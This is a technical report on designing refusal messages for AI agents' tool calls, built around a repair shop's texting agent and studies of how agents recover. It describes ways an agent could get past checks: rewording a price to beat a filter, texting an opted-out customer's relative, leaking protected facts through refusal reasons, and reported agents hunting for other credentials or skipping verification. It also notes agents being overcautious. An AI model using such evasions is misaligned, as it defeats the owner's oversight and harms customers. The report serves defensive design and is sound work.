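| A person's approval | The text offers a refund | Ask |
| Nothing | The customer has opted out | Stop and report |

A *retry* proposes the same call again, unchanged, while the rule still forbids it. The rules are deterministic, so a retry gets the same refusal and wastes a turn. The model can instead *reschedule* the action, which changes only its time, or *rephrase* it, which changes the content or arguments so that the call satisfies the rule and still serves the user's purpose. If the call was refused because the model hadn't read the job record, the model can read it and propose the same text again. This isn't a retry, because the rule no longer forbids the call.

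A model can reword a refused message without correcting it. The shop's price rule looks for a pound sign followed by digits, so a model could get the wrong price through by writing "fifty-eight quid". A refusal that describes the pattern ("no amount after a pound sign may differ from £85") all but shows the model how to do this. It is better to state the rule behind the pattern, which is that the customer must not get a price that differs from her quote.

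Knowing which rule an action broke isn't enough to decide what to do next. The 20:40 text and the class reminder both fail on timing, but only the 20:40 text can wait. For the reminder, the agent should report the problem so that someone can phone.

A text can also fail several rules at once. Suppose a harness tests the time first and stops at the first failure. If the agent tries to text a customer who has opted out at 20:40, the harness refuses with "not before 08:00". The agent reschedules the text for the morning, when the harness refuses it again because of the opt-out, which it could have reported the night before. The owner can avoid this by testing the time last, after any conditions the agent can't fix, or by running every rule and reporting all the failures together.

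A call that was blocked because the check broke down may pass unchanged a minute later. In PraisonAI's framework, if the policy code crashes, the harness blocks the message and returns the text "send_policy evaluation error". This error gives the model no instructions, and the model can't fix the problem by changing its message. The harness should rerun the check a few times itself, then alert a person if it keeps failing.

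### The fields of a refusal

A useful refusal needs five fields:

- The rule is the condition that failed, in the owner's terms.
- The cause is the fact that made it fail.
- The earliest permitted time comes from the calculation over all the time and rate rules.
- The permitted alternatives are actions that the agent has the tools to take.
- A final field gives the conditions, if any, under which to try again.

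It should also make clear that nothing went out, since some tool errors leave this in doubt. For the 20:40 text, the harness might return:

```
result:        not sent
rule:          texts go out only from 08:00 to 20:00, UK time
cause:         it is 20:40 on Wednesday 13 May
earliest time: 08:00 on Thursday 14 May
alternatives:  the same text with send_at set to that time
try again:     not before then
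```

A good next move is to propose the text again with send_at set to 08:00. The agent can do this only if the owner has added that argument to send_text, and suggesting an alternative is useless if the agent has no tool for it. Proposing the same call again at 20:41 is a bad move, and it is worse to finish the run and falsely report that the customer has heard the news.

Suppose instead that the model has swapped two digits in the price:

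```
result:        not sent
rule:          a price in a text must match the quote for the job
cause:         the text gives £58; the quote for job 112 is £85
earliest time: does not apply
alternatives:  the same text with the price as £85
try again:     yes, with the corrected text
```

The agent should normally correct the figure. But if the mechanic has just told it about a discount, the recorded quote may be out of date, and the agent should ask the mechanic to update it. The agent should not try to get past the rule by writing "fifty-eight quid", or by leaving the price out when the mechanic has asked it to tell the customer what she owes.

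The third refusal has no cure:

```
result:        not sent
rule:          no texts to customers who have opted out
cause:         this customer opted out on 3 February
earliest time: none
alternatives:  a note to staff, who can phone her
try again:     no; this covers every text meant for her
```

The agent should leave the note and move on to the next job. An agent that keeps trying might text her husband instead. His number is in the customer file because the shop once repaired his bike, so the message would pass all five rules. The last line of the refusal is meant to discourage this, but the owner would need another rule to prevent it.

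Many refusals in use give the model much less information. A decision in PraisonAI's framework consists of a yes or no and an optional reason, which is empty by default. For a forbidden channel, the model reads that the target "is not permitted by send_policy". PraisonAI's documentation claims that a well-instructed agent will recover, for example by using an allowed channel, but the message doesn't name one and the documentation gives no test results. One of its sample reasons, "exec channel restricted to business hours (9–18)", is more useful, but it omits the current time and the time zone, so the model can't work out how long to wait.

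The wording of a refusal matters as well as its fields. Anthropic advises developers whose hooks add text to Claude's context to write it as facts ("The deployment target is production"), not as system commands. Commands can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection, and Claude may then show the text to the user without acting on it. The advice probably applies to refusals too, because they also reach the model as text from outside the user's request. For example, "The quote for job 112 is £85" is safer than "SYSTEM: you must change the price now".

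Measuring how much a reason helps an agent recover from a refusal would take experiments. Some reasons are better withheld when an outsider may be steering the agent. The three reasons above reveal little, because the shop's agent can already read the job records and the customer file.

### The comparison with HTTP 429

Web servers have sent refusals with a reason for years. A server that has had too many requests from one client can answer with status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and may add a Retry-After header that gives a number of seconds to wait or a date. An ordinary program can handle this with a fixed rule to wait and then send the same request again. In this report's terms, that is rescheduling rather than retrying, so the header's name is slightly misleading here.

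The status codes also roughly indicate what would fix a refusal. Code 403, "Forbidden", generally means that repeating the same request won't help. Nylas's email service returns it when a message breaks a rule about recipients. But its sample code for an hourly limit raises a program error with a message such as "hourly cap reached: 50 sends". This message gives the rule and the cause but not when the next email could be sent, although the code has the stored times needed to work this out.

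A model can use more information than these codes contain. For the 20:40 text, Retry-After would be 40,800 seconds, and the model could make a mistake converting this to a clock time, so the refusal should give the clock time itself. Retry-After also reflects only the limits of the server that sent it. If the texting company's server returns a ten-minute wait at 19:55, the shop's sending hours will end before the wait is over. The harness should include the company's wait in its own calculation and give the model the result. The header also doesn't indicate whether a reminder will still be worth sending after the wait.

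### How current products return the reason

A refusal with a good reason is wasted if it never reaches the model. Products differ in which answers let the run continue:

| Product | Model gets the reason and continues | Run pauses for a decision | Run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hooks | Deny | Ask or defer | A separate "stop" setting |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool guardrail rejects the call with a message | Approval | Tripwire |
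| PraisonAI send policy | Failure message as the tool's result | No | No |
| Agentao | "Denied" message | Confirmation | Only at the limit on turns |

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's kit for building agents. Developers can attach checks called *tool guardrails* to a tool. According to OpenAI, these can reject a call with a message or throw a *tripwire*, an error that stops the run. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, a vendor's guide to adding its own rules, warns developers not to raise an error from a guardrail, because the error either halts the run or is swallowed by another function that handles tool errors. Arcjet's code rejects the call with a structured message instead. OpenAI doesn't apply tool guardrails to its hosted tools or to the built-in tools for running shell commands and controlling a computer.

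In MCP, a tool that fails can return an ordinary result marked with the flag isError, with text that explains the failure to the model. A check inside the tool can refuse a call this way. But if the check is a separate MCP tool called by a Claude Code hook, Claude Code treats isError as a fault in the check and lets the call go ahead. To refuse the call, the check has to return a "deny" decision in the text of its result.

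Claude Code has a similar trap for scripts. A script that exits with code 2 blocks the call, and the model receives the script's error output. But exit code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, doesn't block the call by default, and neither does a script that is missing or takes too long. Developers can change a setting so that a failed hook blocks the call. Command Code, another coding agent, has a similar system. According to its *Hooks Reference*, when a script blocks a call with exit code 2 and gives no structured reason, the model gets only the first line of the script's error output. The model would see only "result: not sent" from the shop's first refusal, so the first line should state the rule and its cause.

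An action that was allowed when the model proposed it may no longer be allowed when a person approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in the Agents SDK, a call that needs approval pauses the run. The developer's program can save the run's state, wait for a decision, and then resume the same run. If the model proposes a text at 19:55 and the owner approves it at 20:10, the harness has to check the sending hours again before sending it. Claude Code runs its hooks again when a deferred call resumes, so the time rule can still refuse the call. But if the model proposes several calls at once, Claude Code ignores "defer" and applies its normal permission settings, so a check that must stop the call should deny it instead.

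Ending the run makes sense when the whole task is forbidden, or when the agent seems to be acting for an attacker. It is a poor response to a single text at the wrong hour, because the agent also abandons its other jobs. If the shop's agent proposes the same refused text three times, a pause is usually better. The owner can see what went wrong, and the agent can resume from the saved state with the next customer.

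## What agents do after a refusal

When the shop's check refuses the 20:40 text, the customer still doesn't know that her bike is ready, and whether she finds out depends on what the model does next. It may propose the same text again, correct it, ask someone or do nothing more. Reddy and colleagues couldn't tell how much giving a reason affects that choice, because every refusal in their airline tests included one. They left a comparison with generic refusals to future work, and Sankar and colleagues have now run one with LeanGuard.

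### Bare refusals and reasons compared

Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Each model attempted every task once with no check, once with LeanGuard giving refusals without reasons, and once with LeanGuard giving reasons. A reason listed the failed rules and the evidence, with a hint in plain English such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The largest model also played the customer.

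In each cell below, the first figure is for bare refusals and the second for reasons:

| Qwen model | Calls stopped | Refused actions recovered | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 426 → 383 | 5 → 5 | 41.4 → 45.3 |
| 2B | 271 → 144 | 8 → 13 | 66.9 → 72.7 |
| 4B | 91 → 62 | 9 → 12 | 79.5 → 82.4 |
| 9B | 88 → 57 | 9 → 8 | 80.9 → 83.1 |
| 27B | 107 → 73 | 3 → 10 | 75.9 → 71.2 |
| All five | 983 → 719 | 34 → 48 | 68.9 → 70.9 |

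Recoveries rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent of refused actions when the model was given reasons. If reasons made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in 50 (p = 0.02).

The models also retried less when refusals came with a reason. The next attempt at the action repeated the forbidden call 30 per cent of the time after a bare refusal and 22 per cent after an explained one. The 2B model made 1.9 attempts per refused action with bare refusals and 1.4 with reasons. The smallest model retried equally often either way, so it may have been unable to use the explanation.

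The effect on finished work is less certain. Without a check, the models completed 72.7 per cent of tasks. Bare refusals lowered this to 68.9 per cent, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). When refusals included reasons, the models completed 70.9 per cent, which is not clearly different from the result with no check (p = 0.21) or with bare refusals (p = 0.13).

The extra recoveries can't account for the whole gain either. When given reasons, the models completed about 28 more tasks out of 1,390, but the number of completed tasks that included a recovery rose only from 25 to 35. The rest of the gain may be luck. The number of different actions refused also fell from 620 to 526, so a model that had read one reason may also have avoided similar mistakes later.

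Almost all of the drop in success caused by the check was in retail, where success fell by 8.6 points when refusals gave no reason and 7.9 points when they did. The retail rules included the over-strict limit of one change per order, which may have caused some of that drop. A mistaken rule still blocks the work even when the model is told the reason for the refusal.

### Why so few refused actions go through

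A recovery rate of 9 per cent looks poor, but many refused actions should never go through. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 refusals that came from policy rules by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed | Refusals | Could the same call succeed later? |
|---|---|---|
| One of its own tools instead | 534 | No |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | Yes |
| Different argument values | 252 | Only in a changed form |
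| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | No |
| The customer's approval | 185 | Yes, if she agreed |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | No |

In 344 cases, about one in five, the correct response was to drop the action, which did not count as a recovery. Most of the 534 refusals in the top row came from telecom agents calling tools on the customer's own phone, which the agents were not allowed to use.

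That leaves 483 refusals, or 30 per cent, where the agent could meet a condition and then make the same call. The recovery count appears to cover mainly these cases, because it tracks refused calls that the agent later proposed again successfully. If refused actions split the same way as refusals, agents given reasons recovered roughly three in ten of the actions they could have recovered this way, and agents given bare refusals recovered fewer than two in ten. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but much less than the raw 9 per cent suggests.

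An owner who wants to measure recovery should therefore exclude actions that the policy forbids, and count separately how often the agent stops when it should. In the shop, an agent that leaves a note for staff about an opted-out customer has stopped correctly.

### The exception of the largest model

The 27B model completed fewer tasks when refusals came with reasons, even though its recoveries rose from three to ten. At first glance, this suggests that explanations distract a more capable model.

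The individual runs don't support that reading. The model completed 43 tasks only with bare refusals and 30 only with reasons. On 51 of these 73 tasks, it received no refusal under either condition, so the kind of refusal can't have caused the difference. The simulated customer had made a different choice, or the model had happened to take another route. Of the other 22 tasks, the model completed 13 only with bare refusals and 9 only with reasons, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

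So the drop is not evidence that explaining refusals harms the largest model, and there is no evidence that it helps that model complete more tasks. The other four models also attempted each task only once per condition, so some of their gains could be noise too. Sankar and colleagues published this breakdown only for the model whose score fell.

### Refusals that no reason can cure

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard against attacks in which the agent lacks permission to act at all. They used seven areas of DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and had LeanGuard give reasons for its refusals. Direct attacks, in which the harmful instruction arrives in the user's message, succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time with no check and 5.9 per cent with LeanGuard. The success rate of indirect attacks, which rely on planted text, fell from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent.

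The researchers had given the agent permission to read the customer's records and public data, but not to change anything. As a result, its success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, and to zero in travel, finance and law. Telecoms was the exception because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes. Success there was 75.1 per cent without the check and 75.3 per cent with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

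The losses had two main causes. Of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that the agents completed without the check but failed with it, 992 first failed when the check blocked the agent from registering a medical patient. Another 810 first failed on a change that the agent had no permission to make. Explaining the refusal couldn't have rescued these 810 tasks, since the agent couldn't grant itself permission. The attack figures are a best case for a business whose agent has to send things. The shop could get similar protection by removing send_text, but then it couldn't message its customers.

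A faulty rule can also block the actions an agent needs to comply with it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls. One draft rule blocked tools until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that look customers up. Even when given a clear reason, "identify the customer first", the agent would have been unable to comply. The system repaired this rule by exempting the lookup tools. The same fault appeared in 4 of 53 draft retail rules.

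When a model writes the advice, it can also tell the agent to take an action that is still blocked. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), code blocks each write tool until a supervising model opens it, which the model does once the agent has met the tool's conditions. The supervising model's instructions require it to open the tool in the same turn that it tells the agent to call it. Otherwise the agent would follow the advice and immediately get another refusal.

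Sometimes the problem behind a refusal can be fixed, but the model doesn't find the fix. In one airline task, for example, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal even though it came with a reason. Reddy and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the model. Across all the airline tasks, 83 of GPT-4o-mini's 250 runs included a refusal. Those 83 runs had 132 refusals in total, so most of them can't have involved a long loop, and a limit on repeats would have affected only a minority.

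### Letting code find the correction

If the arguments caused the refusal, code may be able to find better ones without the model. Sankar and colleagues call this repair. Given the proposed arguments x, their program tries up to 32 alternatives in order of preference and looks for an x′ such that

```
x′ keeps the user's intent   and   check(x′) = allow
```

Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units and has spent 60. The model proposes to spend 70, which would bring the total to 130, so the check refuses. If the task allows a smaller amount, the program can change the 70 to 40, bringing the total to exactly 100. The program then returns the new call with a machine-checked proof that the policy allows it. The proof holds only for the records at that moment, so the new call would still have to pass the ordinary check before it ran.

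The researchers tried this on the 252 refusals caused by argument values and found a proven repair for 88 (35 per cent), in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases the repair sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The program had no alternatives to try for 47 of the refusals, so the list of candidates partly limited its success.

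No agent received any of these repairs, because the search ran after the conversations had ended, but there is some indirect evidence that the repairs were useful. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those 22. It completed the task in only 7 of the other 66. But an agent that can find the right correction is probably better at the rest of the task too, so giving the correction to a weaker agent might help less than these figures suggest.

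Repair may also matter less as models improve. The 27B model accounted for only six of the 252 refusals, and the program couldn't repair any of those.

Whoever writes the list of alternatives decides what "keeps the user's intent" means. Cutting a spend from £70 to £40 may be fine for an advertising budget, but it would not cover a £70 bill. It is safer to include the repair in the refusal as a suggestion and let the model decide whether to propose it. The shop's calculation of the earliest permitted time already works this way, searching for a new value of one argument, send_at, that satisfies every rule.

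Other systems give the model more detail but leave the correction to it. In Sapien, a refusal includes the argument that failed, the test it failed, and the test's source code. Tiffany and colleagues expect this to help when the generated policy has blocked one legitimate route but left another open. They also expect it to help when a planted instruction has diverted the agent, since the refusal can return it to the user's request.

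In *Environment Steering* (2026), a refusal gives the model the failed rule, an explanation and the names of the records that the arguments should come from. The model then has to write a database query that builds the arguments from those records, and code checks both the values and where they came from before the tool runs. In the shop, the model would have to take the price from job 112's record instead of typing a new figure. This would prevent it from mistyping the price again, but it could still query the wrong job.

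### A plan to return to

A reason deals with one failed call, but the model may also have lost track of the larger job. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the agent write a plan before it acts:

1. The model writes a flowchart of tool calls and the conditions for each branch, reusing ready-made plans for standard procedures such as cancellations.
2. A program verifier checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every route through it obeys the rules. If it finds a fault, the model can revise the plan up to eight times.
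3. During the task, a separate check tests every call against the rules, whether or not the call follows the plan.
4. If the check refuses a call, the model gets the reason and the remaining part of the flowchart.

For example, if the agent tries to cancel a booking without checking whether any flight has already departed, the refusal message includes an instruction to check the flights first. The agent does so and proposes the cancellation again, and the rules now allow it. In the normal mode, the agent may also make calls outside the plan, such as looking up another booking, as long as it breaks no rule. A stricter mode refuses any call that isn't in the plan.

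The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule. "Best alternative" is the highest score among no check, a judge model and two systems that check calls against rules without a plan:

| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
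| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these tests. Not all of these large gains come from recovery after refusals. He and colleagues attribute most of Opus's retail failures without a check to excessive caution. It made the expected change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that called for one. In one task, it found everything it needed in eleven lookups, then transferred the customer to a person without making the exchange. The plan specified when to act, which is useful even if the check never refuses anything.

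The researchers also added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only, not verified | 44% | 32% |
| With verification | 46% | 32% |
| With ready-made plans | 50% | 38% |
| With the check on each call | 60% | 62% |

The check on each call made the biggest difference, partly because a task counts as a success only if the agent breaks no rule. The experiment didn't test the check without the plan, so it can't show how much the plan helps an agent recover from a refusal.

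The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, which blocks calls but offers no plan. In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria completed an average of 50.8 per cent of the airline tasks and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers cut the planning attempts from eight to three for these runs to save money, which probably explains why Soteria did worse than in the main test. AgentSpec let through an average of 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria let through none. Soteria's advantage in safety is therefore clearer than its advantage in completing tasks, at least for this model with three planning attempts.

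Planning is also expensive in conversations because the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. Airline tasks with Opus cost an average of 80 cents each with Soteria and 32 cents without a check. On 43 longer office tasks, which need only one plan each, Soteria cost less than half as much as an unchecked Opus. But it completed only 18.6 per cent of them, while the unchecked agent completed 30.2 per cent, or 11.6 per cent if tasks in which it broke a rule don't count as completed. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing their results, so the scores may be somewhat flattering.

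The shop hardly needs any of this to send a text. A plan would be more useful for a job like moving an appointment, where the agent has to find a slot, change the calendar and tell the customer within the permitted hours.

### When a second chance is enough

Some of the benefit of a refusal may come simply from making the model think again. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests this idea with a system called JevAct. Code checks the facts in the records, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If either finds a problem, JevAct discards the call and tells the agent what seems to be wrong.

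With GPT-4.1 as the airline agent, the coded checks and the questions together raised success in a single run of 50 tasks from 50 to 72 per cent. The coded checks alone reached 68 per cent and the questions alone 57 per cent. As a placebo, the researchers sent back every change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it, and success stayed at 50 per cent.

A larger test, with three runs per task and a different simulated customer, had mixed results. The share of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed in all three runs rose from 26 to 28 per cent with the placebo and to 40 per cent with the full system. For gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, it rose from 32 to 42 per cent with either one. GPT-4.1 evidently benefited from being told what was wrong, while gpt-oss-120b gained as much from reconsidering without an explanation. A study of whether explanations help should therefore include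 a placebo, or it may mistake an effect of the pause for an effect of the explanation.

After an agent has revised a change twice, JevAct lets its next proposal through without another check. This stops the agent from getting stuck, but it means that JevAct, unlike a reference monitor, doesn't guarantee that every action is checked. The shop can't use such a limit for its opt-out rule, because an agent that kept proposing the text would eventually send it.

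*ToolSafe* (2026), by Mou, Xue and colleagues, also returns a judgement to the agent, but a model produces all of it. This model checks whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call follows an attacker's instructions, and whether the call is safe, then writes a short explanation that the agent can use in its next step. When Sankar and colleagues ran ToolSafe on their customer-service tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent, which could be chance (p = 0.39). Task success was 71.6 per cent, close to the 72.7 per cent without a guard. This was a hard test for ToolSafe because it looks for harmful requests and attacks, while most of the violations were breaches of company procedure. The comparison doesn't show whether ToolSafe's explanations help agents to recover.

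### Newer models and rules about time

The direct comparison of reasons with bare refusals used only Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. The evidence from the newest commercial models is less direct. *Think Before You Act* tests Claude Opus 5.5 only on telecom tasks, where the main failure is giving up too early. The share of tasks the model completed in all three runs rose from 74.6 to 82.5 per cent. JevAct sent back only about one proposal in every ten runs, and the check on giving up probably accounted for much of the gain. The telecom gain disappeared with a different simulated customer.

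*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how three GPT-5.6 models respond when a tool call times out. A timeout, like a refusal, leaves the agent to decide whether to repeat the call. The agent had a valid idempotency key, which made a repeat safe, and the prompt also mentioned a second key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". The Sol and Terra versions chose correctly all 40 times. In another test, listing the retry option first lowered Terra's retry rate by 17 to 27 percentage points. The wording of a refusal, and the order in which it lists the alternatives, could therefore still affect what a recent model does.

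An agent may also obey a refusal that nothing enforces. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), an agent has to check a server's free disk space, but the server displays a notice telling it to stop, although its credentials still work. Claude Code agents stopped even though a prompt said that the owner had authorised the check. This is encouraging for refusals that mean "stop", but it suggests that a mistaken refusal could also end useful work.

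None of these experiments tests a refused action that would be allowed later. The airline tasks let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, and LeanGuard has a ten-minute limit on confirmations, but waiting can only cause an agent to miss these limits. It is therefore unknown how often an agent that reads "not before 08:00" would set send_at to 08:00, retry at once, or tell the mechanic that the text had been sent.

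Copying a time from a refusal into an argument looks easier than many of the recoveries in LeanGuard's tests, so giving a good reason should work well here. The shop can check this by setting a test clock to the evening and disconnecting the texting service. Half of the proposed texts would get a bare refusal and the other half a refusal with a reason, and the owner would count the correct reschedules, the retries and the false reports of success. The owner would need about 80 texts in each group to tell a 60 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one.

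### A limit on refusals, then a person

Even when told why a call was refused, the Qwen models made the same forbidden call again after 22 per cent of refusals. The harness needs a limit on retries, and the right limit depends on what the model changes between attempts.

The shop loses nothing by stopping the agent at the second identical attempt. It makes sense to allow more attempts when the agent changes the call, because the change may be the correction. But a third attempt seems to add little. JevAct allowed GPT-4.1 one revision instead of two, and its airline success fell from 72 to 68 per cent, a difference of two tasks in a single run. This suggests the shop could set a limit of about three refusals for one message.

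The harness should count refusals by job and kind of message. If it counted them by exact wording, the model could reset the count by changing a comma. A second limit on total refusals, perhaps ten in a run, would catch an agent that moves from one forbidden action to another, such as texting a customer's husband after she has opted out.

When the agent reaches the limit, the harness should block that message for the rest of the run, pass the problem to a person and let the agent continue with its other jobs. Unlike JevAct, it should not let the message through.

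When an agent hands a refused task to a person, that person needs to know what the agent tried to send, which rule stopped it and what it changed between attempts. *NOMOS* gives an example of a useful hand-over. A customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool rejected the request because of a data format problem, and the agent tried again without asking her. A rule refused the second attempt because the first had used up her confirmation. The agent explained that a policy rule had blocked the booking and transferred her to a person, with a summary that named the rule. The hand-over was honest and easy to follow up, but probably unnecessary, since the agent could have asked her to confirm again.

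A check can catch some hand-overs that come too soon. JevAct looks for required steps that the agent hasn't tried, sends them back to the agent once, and then lets the hand-over go ahead. Letting the agent decide at that point is reasonable, because a hand-over to staff sends nothing to a customer. But the researchers turned this check off for the airline tasks, where it had flagged 26 per cent of the hand-overs in otherwise successful runs. The shop could use a narrower version. If the last refusal named a step that the agent can take but, according to the log, hasn't taken, the harness would repeat the reason once before calling the owner.

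Hand-overs also help the owner find bad rules. When an agent repeatedly gets the same refusal, its reading of the policy may be correct, as it usually was with the faulty airline baggage rule. If several hand-overs in a week involve the same rule, the owner should check that rule before looking for a fault in the model.

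## When a refusal reason helps the wrong party

A refusal reason helps whoever controls the agent. That is usually the user, but a planted instruction can give a stranger control, and the stranger then learns whatever the refusal reveals, including facts from records the agent isn't allowed to read. A detailed reason can also show a model how to satisfy the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose, even if nobody has hijacked the model.

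### Refusals that reveal a fact

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that can read files and send email. A planted instruction makes the agent try to open /etc/shadow, the file where Linux keeps scrambled passwords, and the check refuses. But the reason "permission denied", rather than "file not found", shows that the file exists, and the agent can email that fact to the attacker. The email contains no data from the file, so a check that traces where data came from does not flag it.

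A refusal can leak only information the agent couldn't look up, so the repair shop's refusals reveal little while its agent can read the whole customer file. But suppose the owner limits the agent to current jobs and lets it read customers' replies. A man whose bike is in the shop asks the agent to text his ex-wife's number and tell him what happens. If the reason given for the refusal is that she has opted out, he learns that she has been a customer. If the reason is that her number isn't in the customer file, he learns that she probably hasn't. The agent's reply to him can pass all five rules, because he is a known customer and the reply contains no price.

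Websites have the same problem. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, says that a server may answer 404 ("not found") instead of 403 if its owner doesn't want to reveal that something exists. JFrog's software platform does reveal this by default, but *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources* describes a setting that makes it answer 404 instead.

A false "not found" could mislead an agent into adding the woman to the customer file again. The shop can give one true answer in both cases: "The shop can't text this number." But then an honest agent can't tell a customer who has opted out from one whose number somebody forgot to record.

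If the woman is an ordinary customer, the text goes through, which also answers the man's question. To prevent this, the owner needs a rule that every text must be about one of the recipient's own jobs. The refusal for that rule can use the same sentence.

An attacker can learn more from repeated attempts. Chinaei describes one who has the agent try many files and works out from the pattern of answers what the system protects. A limit of ten refusals per run slows this down, but each incoming message may start a new run, so the shop should also count refusals by sender.

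### Marking what the agent does next

Chinaei calls the leak *causality laundering* and defines it by four conditions:

1. The check refuses an action.
2. A later action has an effect that others can observe, such as sending a message.
3. No data returned by a tool connects the two actions.
4. The refusal influenced the later action, so the agent would have behaved differently if it hadn't tried the first action or hadn't seen the refusal.

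These conditions are too broad, because an agent that recovers honestly from a refusal also meets all of them. When the shop's agent reads "not before 08:00" and reschedules its text message, the refusal has influenced a later message without any data being returned. The definition needs a fifth condition, that the later action gives an outsider a protected fact that the refusal revealed.

Chinaei's remedy is the *Agentic Reference Monitor* (ARM), which keeps a graph of the session's tool calls and the data they returned. Most systems of this kind record only successful calls. ARM also records each refusal and links it to the agent's next call. It can't inspect the model's reasoning, so it assumes the refusal may have influenced that call. Before a call runs, ARM follows the links backwards and refuses the call if they lead to an earlier refusal.

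Chinaei tested ARM on just three handwritten attack scenarios, only one of which involves a leak through a refusal. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler version that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Each scenario depends on a feature that the simpler version lacks, so this result shows little more than that the features work as designed. The test did not include a language model, and Chinaei gives no rate of false blocks. The checks took less than a millisecond per scenario.

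Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can refuse a harmless call that follows a refusal, and can miss an attack in which the agent takes other steps first. The false refusals look more serious than he suggests. The published algorithm links a refusal to the next call, whatever that call does, then refuses the call because of the link. The new refusal links to the call after it, so if the algorithm is applied literally, a single refusal would block every later call in the session. He presumably intends something narrower, since his stated aim concerns sensitive actions such as sending email.

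A workable version would mark only refusals that reveal protected information, and would then hold back only messages to outsiders. The shop's opening hours aren't secret, so a refusal that mentions them needn't affect the rescheduled text.

Even then, a hijacked agent could leak information through the timing or order of calls that the rules permit. Tiffany and colleagues note that Sapien doesn't stop this.

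### The argument for bare refusals

If reasons can help an attacker, a cautious owner might prefer never to give them. The argument runs:

- The agent may be working against its user's wishes.
- A reason shortens its search for a call that the check will allow.
- The rule has gaps, meaning that it allows some actions the policy forbids.
- So giving reasons lets more forbidden actions through.

There is good evidence that agents sometimes act against their users' wishes, even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which the agent was trying too hard to help. In one, the agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check, so the agent retried with an option that skips verification.

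A reason plausibly shortens the search for a call that passes, but it's unclear by how much. Sankar and colleagues compared reasons with bare refusals on ordinary customer-service tasks, with no attacker. A bare refusal also reveals information, because each attempt shows whether that call passes. Chinaei cites *Noticing the watcher* (Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio, 2026), in which agents worked out from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them.

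The argument depends most on the gaps. Write A for the calls that the rule allows and P for the calls that the policy permits:

```
gap = calls in A but not in P
```

Telling the agent why a call was refused doesn't change which calls the rules allow. It only helps the agent find an allowed call sooner, which does harm if the owner wouldn't accept that call. If the owner accepts every call the rules allow, this argument against giving reasons fails.

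For a rule that does have gaps, the owner has to weigh the two effects. Let h be the share of refusals after which the agent will look for a way around the rule. Let u be the amount by which a reason raises an honest agent's chance of recovery, and B the value of a recovery. Let v be the amount by which a reason raises the chance that a forbidden action gets through, and L the loss if one does. A reason is worth giving when

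(1 − h) × u × B > h × v × L

Suppose that giving a reason makes an honest agent 4 percentage points more likely to recover, and that each recovery is worth £1. Suppose also that it makes an agent looking for a way round the rules 10 points more likely to send a forbidden text, and that each such text costs £200. If one refusal in a thousand goes to an agent of the second kind, giving a reason gains about 4p per refusal and costs 2p. If it is one in a hundred, the cost rises to 20p and the owner should say less. An owner could easily underestimate this proportion, because a hijacked agent is refused more often than an honest one.

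The values of v and L depend on the rule, and three kinds of rule give very different answers.

**An exact list of recipients.** The shop's rule allows texts only to numbers in the customer file. If the agent can't add numbers to that file, knowing the rule doesn't let it text anyone else, so v is zero and a bare refusal protects nothing. A bare refusal also deprives an honest agent of the hint that it may have mistyped a digit. The reason should state the rule without printing the list, which is private.

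**An approximate content filter.** Suppose a customer has crashed after a repair, and the owner doesn't want any text to admit liability. Code can't recognise admissions in general, so she writes a filter that refuses texts containing any of thirty phrases. The filter misses admissions worded in other ways, so if a refusal names the matching phrase, the model can replace it and the new text may admit just as much. But the filter will also block innocent texts, and an honest agent that gets a bare refusal can't tell what was wrong. A better refusal gives the purpose and an alternative: "Texts must not discuss who was at fault for an accident. Leave a note for the owner." This tells an honest agent what to do without revealing the thirty phrases.

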